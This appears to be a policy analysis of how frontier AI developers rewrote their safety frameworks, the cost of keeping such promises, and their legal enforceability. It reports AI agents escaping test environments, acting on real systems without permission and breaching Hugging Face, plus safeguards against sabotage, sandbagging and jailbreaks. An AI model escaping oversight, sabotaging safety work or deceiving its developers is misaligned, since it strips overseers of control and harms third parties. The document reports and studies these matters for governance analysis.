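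Anthropic's explanation did not depend on evidence from May 2025, so the company could have made the same argument when it wrote the standard. The approaching deadline probably prompted the change. Anthropic may have found that it could not meet the old standard, or its staff may have examined the wording closely only when they had to apply it. An audit of Anthropic's security as of 13 May against the earlier text would help to show which happened.

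### The pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the opening commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. It also turned protection against theft by the most capable states, which the old policy had envisaged for ASL-4, into an industry-wide recommendation. Williams and Freund note that the new text does not make clear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not carry out its own, more modest plans.

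One of Anthropic's three reasons for the rewrite was that its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. It could apply safeguards as a precaution, but inconclusive results gave it little evidence to persuade governments or rivals.

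Anthropic's other reasons were that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to reach the higher safety levels. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

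The company published these reasons on the day of the change, but its official announcement does not contain the word "pause", so someone who relied on it could easily have missed the move away from implied commitments to pause. Karnofsky was much more direct in his personal post the same day. Williams and Freund quote him as calling this move "the biggest change" in the new version.

Anthropic also wrote that it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs", but that it might not be able to do the same at higher levels. It therefore kept the promise it could afford and dropped the ones it expected to be much more expensive. We would expect this if cost determined which promises survive, but a careful company might also do it if it believed that the expensive safeguards would achieve little unless its rivals adopted them too.

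In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. The 2023 promise depended on test results and on whether specified security measures were ready, whereas the new one depends on what the company believes. An outsider therefore has almost no way to show that Anthropic has broken it.

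A company can still pause after removing a promise to do so. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei revealed in the same essay that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

### The threshold for automated research

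Anthropic has redefined its threshold for automated AI research more often than any of its other thresholds. The company added it in October 2024 for models that could significantly advance AI development, then split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

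In February 2026, two weeks after judging that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic removed that level. The only remaining threshold was the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one, which had been Anthropic's working definition of AI R&D-5. A model that could replace entry-level researchers without doubling the pace of progress would have crossed a threshold under the old text but not the new one.

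AI R&D-4 had required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how the company had reduced them. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic no longer promises one. But it had already published a report on Opus 4.6 that covered some of the same material, and it now promises regular risk reports on all its public models. Anthropic may therefore still do some of this work, even though the rewrite removed the guarantee.

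Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified that only a doubling of progress in AI capabilities would count toward the threshold. Readers had noticed that the earlier wording could also mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, which would be easier to achieve because researchers who get twice as much done do not necessarily make progress twice as fast. In its web notes, Anthropic describes the revision as not significantly changing the substance. In the changelog, it also calls the revision mostly a clarification, but acknowledges "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

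The July 2026 revision excluded cases in which AI tools speed up research but other factors cancel the gain. Anthropic reasoned that the two effects might keep canceling out, whereas it wanted to detect the start of a rapid acceleration.

This revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the date on which METR later judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two, while METR calculated that the company's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. The July revision probably did not decide the dispute, which was about how much progress had sped up, because that mattered under either wording.

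By November, Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an analysis described in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). On 10 November the company disclosed that it had concluded the threshold had been met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allowed this because it covered a doubling that Anthropic could "observe or expect".

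The determination counts against the suspicion that Anthropic kept rewriting the threshold to avoid ever having to declare a crossing. It also gives some support to an argument for the rewrite. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy a declaration could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to make one. Once the duties were lighter, Anthropic declared the crossing based on a forecast.

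Lighter duties probably saved the company more than the higher threshold did. If a duty costing $500 million had been due in February 2026 and the new definition postponed it until November, the delay would be worth about $41 million at a 12% discount rate, while halving the duty would be worth $250 million. A reader who looks only for redefined thresholds can therefore miss the more valuable change, which is often in what the company has to do once a model crosses one.

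### Promises that became stronger

Most of the revisions in the table also added something. In October 2024 Anthropic introduced advice from outside experts and internal criticism of its safety assessments. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. The February 2026 version added a category for AI systems that might sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors. It also required a risk report every three to six months, including on some models that only employees use.

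In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of those reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it began to require public disclosure of every redaction. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the February rewrite but became more favourable, partly because no other developer regularly explained its decisions to go ahead with risky models. They also stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

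The rewrite therefore changed the kind of cost Anthropic had accepted. A promise to pause costs nothing until a model approaches a threshold, when it could become enormously expensive, while regular reports cost something every few months, whatever the models can do. In the formula, Anthropic raised its upkeep cost and lowered the cost of compliance. Anthropic is much more certain to pay the upkeep, but it will probably be far less than the cost of a long pause.

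The February version also required Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that the company describes as public targets and not hard commitments. In the policy, Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals the company has completed or substantially changed. One was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set this goal in February 2026 with a target date of 1 January 2027, and recorded it as completed on 6 October. Readers can still check the result against the original wording.

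### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI's 2023 framework covered persuasion and nuclear and radiological weapons, but neither was among the three areas in which the company prioritized testing after its 2025 rewrite. OpenAI openly moved persuasion out of the framework and said it would handle the risk through other policies. It also weakened its rule for releases by replacing the required "medium" rating with a "sufficiently minimize" standard.

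Other changes made the framework stricter. OpenAI made the Critical threshold for cybersecurity easier to reach and promised to halt development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. Under the 2023 version, it would have stopped only if safeguards could not bring the rating down. These changes count against describing the whole rewrite as a weakening, because they made OpenAI's most expensive duty easier to trigger. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, and Astra was close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

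Google DeepMind's second framework, from February 2025, added recommended security levels for its thresholds and a fuller approach to models that might deceive their developers. The third, seven months later, added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some large-scale uses inside the company. The company announced these additions on its blog. But the Future of Life Institute found that the company was also one of the four developers that had weakened or voided a pledge to pause. Companies have good reason to publicize additions, so readers who rely on their announcements will tend to get too favourable a picture.

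xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said that it would revise it within three months, but the new version did not appear until August. It set numerical limits, one of which was that a model should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A number makes a promise clearer because outsiders can run the test and compare the result. It doesn't necessarily make it demanding, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass.

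### Quiet changes within announced rewrites

The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy no longer covered radiological and nuclear weapons or mentioned cyber operations. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the text. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to see these risks as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That may be right, but nobody can check it against later evidence without a stated reason. The policy had only ever treated cyber operations as an ability under assessment, not a formal category, so removing them weakened protection less than removing the two weapons categories.

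Important news about a framework can also appear elsewhere. Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it sells shares, that it had met the automated-research threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic revised the same paragraph of its investor filings twice in about two weeks. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it reported that it had met the threshold, and it deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding that threshold. The policy did not change during this period. Comparing versions of a company's filings, as well as its frameworks, can therefore help readers tell whether a duty has taken effect.

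### Whether developers should be free to rewrite promises

Anthropic wrote its first policy when its models did little more than chat. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and act on their own for many steps. A company that could never revise its rules would have to keep running outdated tests and meeting requirements that no longer addressed the main danger. This justifies many of the changes above, including the new testing methods and the category for sabotage. It is a weaker defence of removing the pause commitment, because a company can update its tests and safeguards while still promising to stop if the safeguards are not ready.

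Williams and Freund make a better argument for that change. If Anthropic had kept the promise, it would have had to either pause and risk falling behind, or use its exception for competitors' conduct and be tempted to understate the risk. They prefer an honest limit to a commitment the company would not follow, and they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they are right, the commitment was never likely to survive, so removing it lowered the expected cost only a little.

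They also point out that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted much more scrutiny while Anthropic was publicly committed to pausing. A risk report that concludes the danger is too high but justifies going ahead is unlikely to provoke the same reaction. In the formula, both the expected penalty and the chance that the company would pay for compliance fell.

The dispute about trust is more difficult. Some critics say that Anthropic employees had told them, in many private conversations, that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them. Others say that people chose their careers partly because of the promise. Karnofsky acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that the policy was binding, and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for it. But he pointed out that the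 company had always been able to revise the policy, and he has said that he saw few specific accounts of who promised what to whom.

Outsiders cannot check private conversations, but the published text supports both sides. Anthropic called its policy "a public commitment" in the first sentence of the 2025 version and put the exception for competitors in a footnote. Williams and Freund conclude that the company gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. If so, Anthropic gained the goodwill of a binding promise while staying free to change course. It has since lost some trust, which may make its new promises less persuasive to employees and the public.

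An honest limit on a promise is most useful when a company states it at the start, before anyone has relied on the promise. Anthropic stated this one after two and a half years, but before it reached the levels at which it expected the promise to become too burdensome to keep. Waiting until a finished model needed an exception would have been much worse.

### Do promises weaken as thresholds approach?

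The dates of the revisions look suspicious. Anthropic revised its policy three times in the 611 days between publishing it and activating the ASL-3 safeguards, and two of those revisions came in the last 52 days. If the three dates had been random, there would have been only about a 2% chance of at least two falling that late. OpenAI rewrote its policy in 2025, three months before it first treated a model as High in biology, and began its next rewrite as Astra approached Critical.

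That calculation exaggerates the evidence, because a reader who picks the 52-day window after seeing the dates will always find one that looks striking. Companies also have an innocent reason to revise their rules as a threshold approaches, since they will soon have to apply them. If that explains the revisions, they should strengthen some promises as well as weaken others. Anthropic's March 2025 version did both, and so did OpenAI's a few weeks later.

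Since early 2025, the leading developers have also nearly always been close to some threshold. Anthropic's models approached the threshold for biological weapons in 2025, then the one for entry-level research, and then the one for automated research. Almost any revision since early 2025 would therefore count as close to a threshold, and there have been very few periods when no threshold was close to use for comparison. The eight changes in the table came from only six revisions by one company, so they are not eight independent pieces of evidence.

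A more informative test is whether a model or safeguard that the company already had would have failed the old rule but passed the new one. The public evidence doesn't clearly show this in any of these cases. The exclusion of insiders comes closest, because Anthropic was about to declare that it met the standard it had just narrowed. Anthropic abolished the threshold for entry-level research only two weeks after judging, with little confidence, that its newest model was still below it.

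A reader can estimate cost without knowing why a promise changed. Anthropic's central ASL-3 safeguards survived the 20 months until they came due, though with a narrower security standard, while its promises to define ASL-4 and to pause did not survive. Giving every promise in a framework the same chance of survival is therefore a mistake. If the $500 million duty in the worked example were an affordable safeguard already in preparation, a reader might put that chance at 0.9, which would raise the expected cost to $144 million. For an open-ended pause, 0.2 might be more realistic, for an expected cost of $32 million.

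## Checking whether breaking a promise has legal consequences

A company that breaks a promise still in its framework faces the expected penalty, the last item in the cost formula. Rost found almost no penalty attached to the developers' voluntary commitments, but since January 2026 California law has required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. To tell whether a particular promise has legal force, a reader needs to know who could act on a breach and what they would have to show.

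| Source of the penalty | Who can act | What they must show | What the company could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety law | State attorneys general, the European Commission | It broke a duty in the law | Fines |
| Deception law | Attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission | It misled people about safety | Penalties, control over its own testing |
| Contract | A customer whose contract includes the promise | It broke the contract | Damages, future business |
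| Securities law | Investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission | It made an important false statement to investors | Compensation, penalties |
| Reputation | Customers, employees, the press | Nothing formal | Sales, staff, goodwill |

A promise on a company's website does not usually give readers a right to sue, though a customer can ask to have it written into a contract. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Officer review major contracts for consistency with its policy. This review helps keep a deal from undermining the policy, but it does not let the customer enforce the policy.

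Securities law is stricter about what a company tells people who buy its shares. In the United States, a company can owe those buyers compensation for an important false statement in its registration documents, even if it didn't intend to deceive. Anthropic discusses its automated-research threshold in its investor filings, so a false statement there could be much more expensive than the same statement in a blog post. But a company that honestly describes its plans and later changes them has not necessarily made a false statement.

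### Laws that apply to the frameworks

| Law | Duties apply from | Maximum fine | Enforcement in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | In force; no publicly known penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Registration open |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | 2 August 2025 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fining powers due from 2 August 2026; no publicly known fine |

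California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, as Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines for violations.

The law lets each company decide what to promise. "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. A company can also change its rules if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that expects to break a promise can therefore avoid the fine by weakening the promise first.

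SB 53 makes it more likely that someone will report a breach. It bars companies from retaliating against employees who manage critical safety incidents for reporting violations to the attorney general, according to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*. If a company retaliates, these employees can sue, but Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) notes that they can obtain only court orders and legal fees.

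The duty to report incidents is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceptively bypass their developer's controls outside testing. A catastrophic risk must involve potential harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold. A developer might therefore not have to file an incident report with the state even if it lost control of its agents and they broke into another company.

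New York's RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so an incident may do little damage to a company's reputation. The fines in the table come from Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

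New York is still building the capacity to enforce the act. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the new oversight office in September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

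The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Developers can sign the code to show that they meet the act's duties for the most capable models, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks. The European Commission fines companies for violating the act, so breaking a promise in the code matters mainly as evidence of a violation. Developers need to publish only a summary of the framework they write under the code, so outsiders see less of these promises.

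### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote documents for these laws that are separate from their voluntary policies. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. It now calls the Responsible Scaling Policy its "voluntary framework" and says in a footnote that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 and designates it as both its framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU code.

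OpenAI's two documents differ in what they cover and in what they require.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (for the law) |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Models covered | Includes models still in development | Models released to the public, and some used internally |
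| Models at the highest level | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No release unless safeguards "sufficiently minimize risk" |
| Careless rivals | OpenAI could relax its safeguards | No such clause |

The legal document OpenAI wrote for regulators is broader than its voluntary framework. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the voluntary framework in 2025, but the legal document covers a related risk, harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and sets no danger levels for it. It ranks the other three risks in tiers from one to three but doesn't list the safeguards each tier requires.

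The most expensive promise, to halt development, is missing from OpenAI's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI made that promise for the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework, which closely matches its highest tier for cyberattacks. In the legal document, OpenAI writes only that it may approve continued development when the remaining risk is acceptable. A prosecutor could argue that this implies a duty to stop when the risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI would decide what was acceptable.

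Anthropic's promises to delay development when it has a clear lead, and to let outsiders review some risk reports, are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53's duty to follow a published framework probably doesn't apply to them unless Anthropic repeats them in its compliance framework.

The companies have sensible reasons for keeping the documents separate. OpenAI says its voluntary framework includes practices that go beyond the law, and Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. If every ambitious promise exposed a company to fines, it would have a reason to promise less. But a company's legally binding framework may not cover the promises its voluntary policy is best known for.

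The separation may not be complete. OpenAI says that the two documents "together describe OpenAI’s practices" and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework to see how it approves releases. An attorney general could use that wording to argue that some of the voluntary text is part of the legal framework. The ban on misleading statements could also apply if a company falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy.

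### Alleged breaches of OpenAI's frameworks

The first public allegation under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that the company released it without them.

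OpenAI told Nolan that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said the extra safeguards applied only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that the model lacked this second ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the original wording did not look ambiguous to him.

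OpenAI handled doubt about cybersecurity differently from doubt about long-range autonomy. It wrote in its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards against misuse. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but it relied on the indirect tests and did not apply the extra safeguards. The Midas Project argued that this was too confident, because an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already achieved the world's best results on tests of completing tasks independently.

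The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty or public finding was known by early December. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI complied, since an investigation can take much longer than ten months. The dispute shows how unclear wording lowers the expected penalty. Before a state can fine a company for breaking a promise, it has to establish what the company promised, and the company can publish its preferred interpretation on the day it releases the model.

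In September the Midas Project made a second set of allegations, this time based on the document OpenAI had written to comply with the law. Forlini reports that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and that the Midas Project considered this a violation. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings in safety reports and frameworks.

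The missing tiers are a weaker basis for a case than the missing assessment of loss of control. OpenAI promised to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", so it could argue that it had no duty to publish them. For hacking, readers could also work out Astra's tier from its Critical rating. But OpenAI wrote that it does estimate the risk from loss of control, and that it publishes details of its assessments when it launches a model. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework assessments that OpenAI published instead did not cover that risk. No outcome of this complaint was publicly known by early December either.

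### Safety promises and deception law

California's largest case so far against a frontier developer relies on laws older than SB 53. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not cite SB 53.

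The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it closely monitored its experimental models and tested them in secure environments, when it had removed safeguards and missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court agrees that the assurances were misleading, the state will not need to show that they appeared in a legally binding framework.

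OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over "a challenge that’s been identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). This doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards, though it may be a good reason to regulate every lab. The case was still at an early stage in December.

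The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). A subpoena seeks evidence and is not a finding that either company broke a promise. Florida has also sued OpenAI under the state's deception law, mainly over harm to ChatGPT users.

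Deception law makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. If a company says it monitors every test and doesn't, a court can compare the statement with the facts, but almost nothing the company does will falsify a statement that it "may consider" a pause. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to use the loose wording that SaferAI's researchers criticized, which also makes its promises cheaper to keep.

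### What the maximum fine amounts to

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is 0.002% of that, and New York's $3 million fine for a later violation is 0.006%.

Such a fine hardly changes the worked example. If a promise costs $500 million to keep, breaking it is far cheaper even if the company is certain to pay $1 million. The fines would match the cost of keeping the promise only if the state proved 500 separate violations. Before any model crosses the threshold, the prospect of one such fine adds at most $240,000 to an expected cost of $80 million.

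The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover could be enough to make a company keep its promise. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. If the company cared only about money, it would keep the promise that costs $500 million if it saw more than a one-in-three chance of the full fine for breaking it. It is uncertain whether the Commission would impose a fine close to the maximum.

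Penalties under deception law depend on how a court counts violations. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court found that OpenAI had misled 100,000 customers and counted each customer as a violation, the maximum would be $250 million. Florida's limit is $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), so the same count would allow up to $1 billion there.

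A court order can be more expensive than a fine. California wants the court to make OpenAI stop its risky testing. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a group of state attorneys general has told the company to stop the tests behind the breach until it can show they are safe. If an order delayed a model that would have brought in 5% of OpenAI's revenue, each month of delay would postpone or lose about $200 million in sales, roughly 200 times the maximum SB 53 fine.

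Investigations also cost money before anyone proves a breach, because lawyers must collect documents and executives may have to testify. According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), Anthropic has said that the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* lists lost user goodwill among the risks of violating SB 53. That loss could be much larger than the fine for a company that sells its models to banks and hospitals as the careful choice, and much smaller for one whose customers care mainly about price.

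## Counting what was paid when thresholds were reached

The $500 million compliance cost in the worked example is invented, because no developer is known to have published the full cost of keeping one of its promises. But since May 2025 several models have reached a capability threshold, or come close enough for their developers to add safeguards, and parts of the cost are public. For each episode, a reader can note the threshold, the safeguards, the delay, the computing cost and the limits on sales, then check whether the framework required them, because only spending that results from the promise counts.

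| Episode | Threshold | Main safeguards | Known delay | Extra computing | Limits on sales | Required by the framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3, not ruled out | Filters, over 100 security controls | None disclosed | "Moderate" | Filters on a narrow range of requests | Yes |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High in biology, as a precaution | Stronger safeguards and security | None disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes |
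| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None | Limited access | No general release at first | Not disclosed | Selected partners only | No |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | None announced | Automatic blocking of escape attempts | Several weeks of some training | Not disclosed | None known | No |
| OpenAI, Astra, August to September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Isolation, encryption, monitoring | Two weeks or more of some training | About 20% on monitored work | Advanced hacking work for testers only | In part |
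| OpenAI, September to October 2026 | None announced | No internet access during training | 11 days | Not disclosed | None known | Unclear |

### Anthropic's filters for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4, 20 months after it first published the threshold for them. By then the threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model on some tests related to such weapons. Some outside testers reported that Opus 4 behaved differently from any model they had tested.

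Anthropic's policy required the stronger safeguards because the company could not rule out that Opus 4 needed them. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had already decided to use them on its next most capable model, whether or not it had established a need, so that it could prepare early and learn from experience. The policy still seems to be the reason for much of the spending. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) state in *Constitutional Classifiers* that they developed the filters as part of Anthropic's commitments under the policy.

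The filters are AI models. One checks the user's request, and a second checks the answer as the main model generates it and can cut it off. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals.

Sharma and colleagues tested an early version of the filters aimed at chemical weapons. With the filters, the system refused more than 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14% without them. The filters increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also raised the share of refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal for every 260 requests.

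Anthropic launched Opus 4 with filters aimed only at biological weapons. It described their computing overhead as "moderate" but gave no figure, so 23.7% is only a guide to the overhead in May 2025.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then made the filters much cheaper to run. The company first replaced the separate readers with a single filter that judged each answer together with the request. This filter was harder to fool but cost about 50% more to run. The company then put a small filter in front of a stronger one, so that only about a tenth of the traffic reached the second. Finally, it added a simple detector that reuses calculations the main model has already made while writing its answer.

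The final system cost less than one-fortieth as much as the single filter. Since the single filter cost 1.5 times as much as the original pair, the final system cost at most 1.5/40, or 3.75%, as much as the original pair. If the original pair added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the final system would add at most about 0.9%. This estimate is rough because the researchers did not use the same main model throughout. In a trial alongside the live service, the final system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or one request in 2,000.

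If Anthropic spent $1 billion a year running the models behind these filters, the original overhead would cost $237 million and the new one about $9 million. A developer that estimated the cost of this promise from the first working version would have put it at more than 20 times what it later became. This helps explain why Anthropic could say in 2026 that it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs".

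The other half of the ASL-3 safeguards was security for the model weights, for which Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls. Employees who want access to the weights must now give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The company also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit would make them slower to steal and give staff more time to notice.

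Only some of this security spending counts as a cost of the promise. Anthropic describes many of the controls as best practices that other security-conscious organisations follow, and a company with valuable software would probably have adopted some of them anyway. The limit on outgoing data is easier to attribute to the policy, because Anthropic considers it more unusual and specific to protecting weights.

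Anthropic disclosed no delay to Opus 4 and kept the model on general sale. Organisations doing legitimate work in sensitive fields could apply for exemptions from some of the filters, which would have further reduced the business it lost.

### OpenAI's High rating and Google DeepMind's routine safeguards

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology two months after Anthropic released Opus 4. OpenAI's framework required safeguards before the release of any model with that rating, even if the rating was a precaution. In June 2025, OpenAI had described plans that included more testing, work with outside experts and extra security.

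There are no public figures for the computing overhead of these measures, any product delay they caused, or any sales OpenAI lost because of them. Preparing in advance probably shortened any delay, but engineers had to do the work earlier, when they could have been building something else.

Google DeepMind has no comparable episode with a clear date. The closest equivalent is its routine use of safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. This could cost more than waiting until the threshold is reached, because the spending starts sooner, but outsiders cannot separate that spending from the ordinary expense of building a model.

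### The restriction on Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology partners, although the model was finished and other customers would presumably have bought it. This appears to be the clearest case of a developer giving up sales for the sake of caution.

Anthropic's policy does not seem to have required the restriction. DGI attributes it to the model's hacking ability, but Anthropic had never set a capability threshold for hacking, and its policy no longer mentioned cyber operations. The remaining thresholds covered biological and chemical weapons and automated AI research. The category for AI systems that might sabotage important work did not require a limited release for a model that could help hackers.

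The lost sales therefore don't belong in the cost of Anthropic's if-then commitments. They are evidence that the company will sometimes hold back a product when nothing requires it to. Anthropic also had ordinary business reasons for caution, since a customer who used the model for a major attack could have exposed the company to lawsuits and damaged its reputation. How much revenue it gave up is not public.

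### Astra from the first warning to release

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both dealing with incidents in which their agents had acted on real computer systems without permission during tests. OpenAI responded by immediately stopping research-cluster work that let frontier models run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each job before letting it resume.

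OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause it tested its research systems against attack and extended its monitoring to more of its work.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from new tests that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

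On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold. The company restarted that run on 28 August. OpenAI describes the larger runs it held back as training for future versions of Astra, so their delay affected later products more than the one about to go on sale. Altman likewise said that the pause affected later releases and that he still expected to ship new models soon, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

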